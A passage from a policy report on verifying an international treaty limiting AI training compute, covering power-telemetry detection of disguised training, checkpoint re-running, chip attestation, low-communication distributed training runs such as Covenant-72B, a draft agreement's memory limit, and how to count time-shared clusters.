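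In April 2026 Ansari rated the classification of workloads as deployable where operators cooperate, but found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Four studies published since then have included such tests:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip.
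- Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole facility and searched for the training cycle in its readings.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 during permitted work, and then flagged anything that looked different.

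| Study | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of classifications correct, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% correct on the hardest unfamiliar cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correct on unfamiliar models | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of openly run training detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day for the most effective disguise |
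| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings of undeclared training flagged | The same rate across five kinds of disguise |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies measured different things on different scales. A small error rate can also cause a lot of work in a large hall. If 12,000 chips were all answering users' requests and the 3.06% false-positive rate applied to each chip separately, the classifier would wrongly flag about 370 of them in one pass.

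However, disguising a training run slows it or increases the computation it needs. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the small-scale training runs by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best against the facility meter did not slow the chips, but the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. An owner who needs twice as many chip-hours is also easier to catch through the chip-hour accounts.

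Kimpson's method is the closest to what a treaty with declared jobs would need, since inspectors do not have to guess how an owner might disguise training. In one day of recordings, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so a weather simulation that the owner forgot to declare would also set it off. If the owner secretly trains a model while the permitted work is being recorded, the monitor may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and occasionally test the monitor with known training.

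All these methods need further work before a treaty could rely on them. The studies with external probes used a single chip, the facility study used simulated data, and Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with at most eight chips. Their method also needs protected sensors and signed readings to prevent the operator from forging the data.

Power readings reveal less than a copy of the model would, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the structure and even the parameters of models from physical signals. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second should reveal far less than a probe on one chip that takes millions.

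### From training to joint training

To apply the job test, an inspector has to know which chips are training and which of those belong to the same run. Several of Hall D's tenants may lawfully be training models at the same time, so 10,000 training chips could belong to one run or to fifty. Because chips in a synchronised run wait for each other at every step, their power use should rise and fall together.

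Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, looked for this pattern across several sites, using the one-second readings that grid operators already collect. They calculated how much of the variation in the sites' power use a single common pattern could explain. If every pair of N sites has the same correlation ρ, the share is:

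index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The index is one-third when the three sites have nothing in common (ρ = 0) and 1 when they are in perfect step. The calculation also shows how much each site contributes to the common pattern, which would help an inspector decide whether Hall C belongs with the campus.

In a simulation of three sites drawing 200 to 250 MW each, the detector flagged 52% of the synchronised periods and 20.8% of the normal ones, which is too inaccurate to prove a violation. This was partly because the sites' cooling systems also ran in a common cycle, which raised the detector's index to about 0.52 in normal periods. The test was also easier than a real inspection, because Chaudhary and colleagues labelled a period as synchronised when the power use of two sites was strongly correlated. They did not test whether the detector could tell joint training from other causes of correlation.

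Low-communication training would make the task harder still, because the groups of chips don't need to stay in step between exchanges. The lack of a shared rhythm therefore proves little, although a shared rhythm is still good evidence of a joint run.

Power use is also a poor measure of how much computation a chip has done, since the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a perfect power meter could not rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips it was 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared number format, a figure that can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the inspector could also re-run the declared work.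 If that lower figure applied to the 24,000 H100s in Halls A, B and C, the owner could still hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, but it would take about 83 days instead of 12.

### Re-running parts of a declared run

An inspector can check what a job computed by repeating part of it. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and gives the inspector a hash of each one, which would reveal any later change to the checkpoint. After the run, the inspector picks segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

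If a share s of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is at least:

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a developer has invented 10% of the segments in a training run's record, an inspector needs to check 29 segments to have a 95% chance of detecting it, or 299 if only 1% are invented. The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspector will choose.

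Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach together with a statistical check on three small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The combined method scored 0.906 to 0.976 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that is lowered by both missed cheating and false accusations. It rejected 0% to 4.4% of honest runs.

Honest runs can fail because computers round decimal numbers. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, and the differences can grow over many steps. One solution is to allow a margin of error. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much honest results differed across ten GPUs and rejected only larger differences. With fixed training settings, they wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments, and the whole system added 14.3% to the computation. The other solution is to force every chip to calculate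 in exactly the same way:

- *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete training run in which anyone can repeat every step exactly, even on a home computer. The price was that the core calculations ran several times slower than usual.
- *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports an exact repetition of 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced the computation needed by combining quick tests of the model's behaviour with an occasional repetition. They tried this on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Progress has been fast, but DeepSeek-R1 has nearly fifty times as many parameters as the largest model in any of these experiments.

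Re-running shows that the declared computation produces the declared model. It does not directly show how many chips did the work, since the result can be the same whether 8,000 chips worked for 36 days or 24,000 for 12. An inspector can get a minimum from the times at which the developer hands over the hashes:

chips ≥ FLOP between two checkpoints ÷ (seconds between them × peak FLOP per second per chip)

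If a run advances by 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, it needs at least 9,600 H100s at 100% utilisation, or about 24,000 at 40%. An owner who had declared only 8,000 would be caught. But the method gives only a minimum, because a developer could finish early and hand over the hashes slowly.

An owner could also present pieces of different runs as one continuous run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the rules for declared work should exclude this. Re-running cannot reveal a job that the owner never declared, so inspectors still need chip-hour accounts and outside measurements to find undeclared jobs.

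This is the most intrusive kind of evidence, because the inspector needs the model's parameters, the training data and the code. Su and colleagues state that their system does not keep data private during a dispute. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but they call this a tall order.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run followed the declared procedure while keeping the model and data secret. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of treaty proposals and found that four included cryptographic proof of training and three included re-running.

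The technique is far from ready for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources needed for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters by measuring individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. It did not prove a complete training run. Su and colleagues consider such proofs still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models. Such a proof would also have the same gap as re-running, since it would cover only the work that the developer chooses to prove.

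### Signed reports from the chips

The most direct evidence for the job test would be a list of the participating chips, signed by the chips themselves. Recent Nvidia chips can already sign reports about their own condition. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the chip derives a signing key from a built-in secret and from measurements of its internal software. A verifier follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

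This proves that a genuine chip is running approved software, but not which job it is working on. *PAL*M* (2026) links such reports to a particular training run. Its prototype used one H100 and the small language model GPT-2, and each report took about a second. For a large run, thousands of chips would have to sign reports that name the same job and identify the chips they are working with. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypted connections between chips as a basis for this. They list protection against tampering and the variety of network designs among the unsolved problems.

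A list of signed reports would disclose the size of the cluster but nothing about the model's parameters or data. But the list could be incomplete. An owner who used 24,000 chips could submit reports from only 8,000, and every signature would still be valid. To rule this out, the hardware would have to record where the parameters went. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that encrypt data for one particular recipient and log each transfer. Together, the encryption and logs could show that a model had only ever reached a specified set of chips.

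A state might also extract a chip's secret key and forge its reports. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. Ansari cites an estimate that governance functions inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor beside each existing chip. They thought engineers could probably design and test one in under two years.

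## Training spread over several sites

Large companies and groups of volunteers already train single models across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers often confuse these two cases. In their terms, training is distributed when one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, and decentralised when a community supplies the chips and no central body is in charge. Halls A, B and C would be a distributed cluster if they trained one model together. Network E, with its 700 volunteer sites, is closer to a decentralised cluster.

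To an inspector, a company that joins large campuses looks very different from a volunteer network. The company has a few enormous buildings and a lot of fibre, while the volunteers have small sites and ordinary internet lines. A state that secretly spread a training run over small sites would combine features of both, because one organisation would control hardware that looked like a volunteer network's.

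### Campuses joined by fibre

Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Kryś and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as later examples, and note that the distances between the sites are not public. Google split the Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, possibly all on one campus. If they did share a campus, the run would be a case like Halls A and B.

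Microsoft has been more open about joining distant campuses. It brought a data centre in Atlanta online in October 2025 and connected it to one in Wisconsin, as TechInformed reported. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft said in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it joins sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. The company added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in one year for a network that carries only AI traffic. Some of the cables are new, and Microsoft repurposed others it already owned, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

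Microsoft describes this network in terms that would satisfy the network and job tests. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, as saying "it's running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", which nearly matches the job test. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the network as joining the sites into "a unified fabric". The network also runs OpenAI's work. But it is unclear how much data the line between Wisconsin and Atlanta can carry, or which models, if any, have trained on both campuses at once.

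Suppliers are preparing for more training across several sites. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Broadcom sells a networking chip that can connect more than a million processors in several data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Broadcom Chip to Power AI by Linking Up Smaller Data Centers* (2025). The chip is meant for operators with older, smaller facilities that are fairly close together.

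Much less seems to be public about Chinese operators. It is unclear whether any of them trains one model across distant sites, or how fast the links between their sites are. This is awkward for a treaty in which China would be one of the two main parties, and a reason to make both sides declare those links as well as their chips.

### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

Epoch AI calculated that a company could train one model across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. Together the sites would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would join them. In about 100 days they could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 5,000 times the 10^25 FLOP that Halls A, B and C could reach in 12 days.

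The calculation turns on how long the sites spend averaging their gradients after each training step:

- The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradients at 16 bits each come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits.
- Each step takes about 4.8 seconds of computation.
- The links carry 6 Pbit/s (6 × 10^15 bits per second) in each direction, so sending the gradients takes about 0.19 seconds.
- Light needs another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the fibre.

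The exchange therefore adds about 0.22 seconds to a step of nearly five seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. In practice, they could reduce the delay by sending the first gradients while still computing the last ones.

A speed of 6 Pbit/s is 300 times that of the line to Hall C and 30 times that of a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that linking the campuses at this speed would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the chips another $150 billion. Cost is therefore no obstacle to linking campuses, but getting permits for thousands of kilometres of trenches might be.

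Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus as long as they can get enough power for it. More links between sites mean more faults, and some training methods need more communication than any long-distance line could carry. The main reason to spread out is the difficulty of getting enough power from the grid at one site. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 MW or more takes over 55 months to process, and power companies hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Most multi-site clusters would be spread out for ordinary commercial reasons, and their owners would have no motive to conceal the links.

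The smallest of the 23 sites would hold chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so a co-location test with a threshold of 10,000 would cover each site separately. It would miss only the total of about nine million, which matters if the treaty has a second, higher threshold or if the parties want to know how large a model the owner can train. This omission matters more in cases like Hall C, where a site is below the threshold by itself but the combined total is above it.

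### One update over two kinds of line

A smaller model shows how much depends on the link. An update for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. Sending it once takes:

- 1.12 × 10^12 ÷ (20 × 10^12) ≈ 0.06 seconds over the 20 Tbit/s line between Hall C and the campus
- 1.12 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, over one of Network E's 1 Gbit/s lines

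If a training step takes five seconds, the first delay takes up about 1% of the three halls' time, so they can train as they would in one building. The volunteers would spend nearly all their time sending updates if they trained this way. They have to send updates less often or make each one smaller, and in practice they do both.

### Low-communication training, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method in 2023 under the name DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". One round goes as follows:

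1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records everything that changed during those steps.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the averaged update to the starting copy, so that all the copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

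With M sites, the averaged update is:

update = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (parameters at the start − parameters at that site now)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and, after 500 local steps, has reached 1.02, 1.06 and 1.10 at three sites. Subtracting each of these from the starting value gives −0.02, −0.06 and −0.10, which average −0.06. Subtracting that average from the starting value gives 1.06, the plain average of the three copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also keeps some of the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, notes that this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

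The sites exchange one update instead of 500, so total traffic falls by a factor of 500. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments lost only a little quality at that setting. The sites still need a fast connection because they all send their updates at once. A later version avoids this by splitting the model into fragments and sending them at different times while the chips keep computing.

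Sites can also compress what they send. In the largest run over the internet so far, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per number) to 64 × 14 = 896, about 146 times smaller. The site added what it had left out to the next round's update, so small changes eventually reached the other sites.

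The two savings work together. In that run, sites computed for 20 minutes and took 30 steps between exchanges, which is 40 seconds per step. For the model with 70 billion parameters and a 1 Gbit/s line, the same rhythm gives:

| What a site sends | Time to send it | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Full update after every step | 19 minutes | 3% |
| Full update after every 30 steps | 19 minutes | 52% |
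| Compressed update after every 30 steps | 15 seconds | 99% |

The table leaves out the extra time it takes to receive the other sites' updates. Even so, the last row shows why an ordinary internet line no longer rules out a training run of this size.

### Large operators use it too

Low-communication training began as a way to use slow lines, but it can also help big companies cope with chip failures. When thousands of chips work in step, the failure of one can stop them all. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds. In Google's method, a central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. In Google's simulation, a cluster of 2.4 million chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single group and 86% of the time when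 divided into 16 groups.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google has also tried the method on real hardware, training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 Gbit/s of network capacity between them. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of connection. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average test score was only slightly lower with the new method, at 64.1% compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

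These results make an owner's wealth a less reliable guide to the speed of its cables. A company with several large campuses may soon train across them without building a network like Epoch AI's 6 Pbit/s ring. Low-communication training could also become normal within a single campus because it protects against failures, so inspectors could not treat it as a sign that an owner is hiding something.

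### Models trained over the internet

Four runs show the progress of training over the internet. The last column gives estimated training compute, based on the common rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 |
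| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 sites at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run as of late 2026. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much bigger model on the same network, but it is unclear whether that run took place.

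The quality of models trained across several sites has also improved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, Lidin and colleagues measured 24.2% for Consilience, 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 67.1% for Covenant-72B. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 was trained on almost twice as much data as Covenant-72B, though Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

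Pluralis-8B is smaller than the models trained in the other runs, where each site held a complete copy. *Agora* (2026), by the start-up Pluralis Research, explains that each Pluralis-8B contributor held only one stage of the model, so nobody ever had all of it. Consumer chips with little memory could therefore be used. Contributors joined and left freely during the 40 days of training.

All four runs are large enough to require monitoring under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and Covenant-72B reached almost half of the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. The draft would have covered every Covenant-72B site even without evidence of a joint run, because each site's eight B200s have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s, and the draft's limit is 16. INTELLECT-1, which had eight H100s per site, and Pluralis-8B, which used consumer chips, would be harder to cover.

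### What slow lines cost

Training across several sites leaves chips idle while the sites exchange updates. In the INTELLECT-1 run, chips computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 82% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report 94.5% for Covenant-72B, with pauses of only 70 seconds, on lines limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with the pauses, because each compressed update is about 2 GB and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit/s takes ten minutes. The reported pause would fit lines about eight times as fast, so the limits may be in megabytes per second. If so, the sites had good business connections, which are still much slower than the 25 Gbit/s in the draft agreement.

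The larger cost is in the quality of the model. Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, it follows this formula for N sites:

extra computation ≈ N^0.195

The factor is about 6 for 10,000 sites, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. It is about 3.6 for Network E's 700 sites, so the network's 11,200 chips would do the work of roughly 3,100 in one hall. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond eight groups, and better methods may reduce the loss.

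A limit on the size of a training run partly offsets this problem because it counts every operation, whether useful or wasted. If Network E stopped at 10^25 FLOP, its model would be about as good as one trained in a single hall with 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit on cluster size has the same effect only if it covers all 11,200 chips and inspectors find them.

### How each test copes

Applied to real runs, with 100 Gbit/s as the stated link speed, the three tests give these results:

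| Run | Co-location test | Fabric test | Job test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job on Microsoft's two campuses | Two clusters | One cluster | One cluster |
| Google's model in four regions | At least four clusters | Depends on how the treaty measures the link | One cluster |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 clusters | About 20 clusters | One cluster |
| Pluralis-8B | Up to 330 clusters | Up to 330 clusters | One cluster |

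The co-location test never identifies sites that train together as a single cluster, but it can still cover a participant that is large enough by itself, as the Covenant-72B sites show.

The fabric test works well for Microsoft's case, assuming that the dedicated network has channels as fast as the 800 Gbit/s ones in Epoch AI's design. An inspector can find the equipment where the fibres enter each building, and the owner can't easily deny that two campuses share a network built for AI. The test starts to fail with the Google run. Google's data centres probably have far more than 100 Gbit/s between them for everyday traffic, so the four regions count as one cluster if the treaty measures the whole cable's capacity. They count as four if it measures only the capacity that the training run used, which was 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The first measure would also join almost all of a large cloud company's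 data centres into one cluster, whatever their chips were doing. No threshold would work for sites on ordinary internet lines, since any speed low enough to include them would include most of the internet.

Only the job test counts the chips correctly in all four cases, but it needs one clarification for runs like Pluralis-8B. The parameter reading counts chips that change the same set of parameters, but in Pluralis-8B each contributor changed a different part of the model. The treaty would have to state that all parts of one model belong to the same set. This rule would also cover ordinary data halls, where engineers divide a model among many chips.

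It is hard to prove from one site that a training job is shared. An inspector at a Covenant-72B site would have found eight or more busy chips and a burst of traffic every 20 minutes. Each site uploaded its update to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded it from there, so the network records would have looked like those of an ordinary storage customer. The chips would clearly have been training something, but the inspector could not have told from them whether 19 other sites were training the same model.

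Comparing sites is more productive. In the Covenant-72B method, all participants hold the same parameters after each exchange. If inspectors hashed the models at two sites at that moment and the hashes matched, the owners could hardly claim to be running separate jobs. Inspectors would need access to both sites and would have to time the hashes well. The comparison is less reliable with Google's method, in which groups receive updates at different moments, and it fails with Pluralis's, in which contributors hold different parts of the model.

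The coordinator's records are better evidence where inspectors can get them. In Google's method, a central program keeps track of every group that has contacted it. Covenant-72B used a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to coordinate and pay its participants, and Lidin and colleagues could use that ledger to count at least 70 of them over the whole run. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it. A system without a coordinator would leave inspectors no complete list of participants.

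Spreading training over several sites also makes enforcement harder. Switching off one building stops a run that depends on it, but training with Google's method continued after entire groups of chips were lost, and the chips rejoined the run when they came back. Volunteer networks are built to keep training when participants leave. To stop such a run, a treaty body would have to reach most of the sites or the coordinator, and Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a coordinator might have no obvious point at which to intervene.

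### The memory limit in the draft agreement

The original definition of a "covered chip cluster" included joint work, so training spread over small sites was already illegal. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that modelling by the drafters' institute found a gap in practice. The amendment of April 2026 adds "or accelerator memory" to the limit on computing capacity. A set of chips now counts as a covered cluster if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total.

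For H100s the two limits are the same. They differ for older chips, which are slow but have a lot of memory. An A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of an H100's speed, and its larger version has the same 80 GB of memory. The limits therefore work out as follows:

- by computing capacity: 16 × 989 ÷ 312 ≈ 50 A100s
- by memory: 1,280 ÷ 80 = 16 A100s

Memory matters because in most low-communication training each site has to hold a complete copy of the model. It also has to hold the gradients and the running averages that guide each correction, which together take several times as much space as the parameters. If all this doesn't fit, the site has to split the model with other sites and exchange intermediate results with them throughout every training step. A cap on memory therefore limits the size of model that a small site can easily help train,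 whereas a cap on computing capacity only makes the site slower.

Under the amendment, secretly training a very large model on unregistered hardware would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites, according to MIRI. Using more sites would also reduce the model's quality. By the formula above, with five times as many sites, matching the original quality would take about 37% more computation. MIRI's figures come from a simulator that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so they are better read as rough estimates.

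The new limit also covers more harmless owners. A university laboratory with forty 80 GB A100s has about 12.6 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, which was below the old limit, but the chips' combined 3,200 GB of memory is two and a half times the new one. The laboratory would have to register the chips and probably move them to a declared facility. Owners could also keep fewer newer chips unmonitored if those chips have more memory. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB, so the most an owner could keep unmonitored falls from 16 to nine.

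The amendment lets inspectors apply both the memory limit and the computing limit by counting chips at one address. They would therefore depend less on proving a joint job, although what they have to prove about one stays the same. To find the sites, the parties would locate and register most existing chips when the agreement began, protect and reward people who reported secret projects, and let the United States and China demand inspections at suspicious places. Rahman (2026) recommends similar measures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and adds forensic accounting, which traces the money spent on hardware.

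### How serious a threat are small sites?

Sceptics made their case in Transformer's March 2025 article. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that the internet was too slow and unreliable for training the most advanced models on ordinary computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing hardware, thought the fears about regulation were overstated because only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough computing capacity, even in several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Anyone secretly using many smaller data centres would still need sites too big to hide and large amounts of fibre between them.

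The argument about bandwidth has weakened the most. The largest model trained with DiLoCo at the time had 10 billion parameters, and a year later Covenant-72B had seven times as many. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections were unlikely to limit such training soon. The argument about fibre is also weaker, because low-communication training needs much less of it. Kryś and colleagues add that the United States has a large amount of unused buried fibre, which an operator could use without digging.

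The argument about chips has held up much better. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes where the chips can be located but does not reduce the number a developer needs. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet up to the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time. The computation used in internet training was growing by a factor of 20 a year, compared with 5 for conventional training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade.

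Older distributed computing projects suggest how large a training run spread over many sites could be. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures don't carry over directly, because training is very different work from simulating proteins. The equipment behind Bitcoin suggests a higher ceiling. It is worth about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI hardware for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

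The draft agreement's ban begins at only about twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Small sites could therefore undermine such a limit long before they could compete with Microsoft or Google, so whether they can match the largest models is the wrong test for a treaty.

But Covenant-72B was an open project, so its organisers could advertise for participants, pay them and publish the results, which a secret project could not do. Its success is good evidence that the method works, but does little to show that anyone could assemble the chips unnoticed. MIRI thinks a secret network of the necessary size would be highly unlikely to stay hidden, because it would involve tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. That judgement depends on whether spies or whistleblowers would expose the network, which a simulator cannot test.

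Transformer's article warned that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites because it needs fewer exchanges between chips. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated practice answers for a model with 32 billion parameters, while a separate group of chips trained it. Generating the answers took about four times as much computation as the training. The machines could use a version of the model that was a few steps out of date, so they hardly ever had to wait for the network. If most of the work in future runs is of this kind, using small sites will reduce efficiency less. Slow connections will then do less to deter developers from splitting up their runs, and a treaty will have to rely more on its register of chips.

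## Clusters shared over time and between cloud customers

A register of chips shows where the hardware is, but not how its use changes. The same chips can train one model at night and serve forty customers by day, and one customer can rent chips in four places at once. Both practices are normal in the cloud business and make it harder to say how big a cluster is.

### How a scheduler shares out time

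A developer asks the scheduler for a number of chips, say 600, and the job waits in a queue until that many are free. Training jobs usually have to start on all their chips at once, because each chip holds part of the model or processes part of the batch. After that, the operator has several ways to make room for other work:

- Sharing: the scheduler gives the same chips to different jobs in turn, for example one by day and one by night.
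- Pausing: when a more urgent job arrives, the running job saves a checkpoint, gives up its chips and goes back into the queue.
- Resizing: the job restarts from its checkpoint on 400 chips instead of 600. Each chip processes a larger part of the batch, and the remaining work takes about half as long again.
- Resuming: the job loads its checkpoint on any suitable chips that are free, which may be in another building.

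Cloud companies also sell spare capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back at short notice, so many customers already use software that can handle interruptions.

None of this affects the co-location test or the fabric test, since the chips and cables stay where they are. Under the job test, the cluster changes whenever chips are reallocated. In a week when Halls A, B and C train one model together, they are one cluster of 24,000 chips. If each hall starts its own job the following Monday, they become three clusters of 8,000, each below the 10,000-chip threshold. By then the joint run has completed 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of 10^25, and the owner can keep the checkpoint and resume the run when the halls are free.

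### Four ways to count

A treaty that uses the job test therefore has to say when inspectors count. There are four obvious methods:

- A snapshot is the number of chips working on the job at the moment of inspection.
- The peak is the largest number that worked on it at any moment in a period.
- The average is the number of chips at work, averaged over every hour of the period.
- A window count adds up all the chip-hours the job used in the period.

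The results differ widely for four patterns of use over 30 days, or 720 hours:

| Use | Snapshot | Peak | Average | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run gets all of Hall D for eight hours every night | 12,000 at night, 0 by day | 12,000 | 4,000 | 2.88 million |
| Halls A, B and C train one model for a week, then stop | 24,000 that week, 0 afterwards | 24,000 | 5,600 | 4.03 million |
| One job tests all of Hall D for an hour | 12,000 during that hour, 0 otherwise | 12,000 | 17 | 12,000 |
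| One run uses 9,000 chips all month | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6.48 million |

The run on 9,000 chips does by far the most training, but it never exceeds the 10,000-chip limit by any of the first three counts, because a cluster limit caps only the speed of training.

The night run in Hall D is more troublesome. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.02 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so the time it needs is:

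- with all of Hall D around the clock: 7.02 million ÷ (12,000 × 24) ≈ 24 days
- with all of Hall D for eight hours a day: 7.02 million ÷ (12,000 × 8) ≈ 73 days

An inspector who arrives during office hours would never see this run. A visit at a random hour has a one-in-three chance of catching it, and eight such visits have a 96% chance of catching it at least once, but only if the owner gets no warning and must admit inspectors at any hour.

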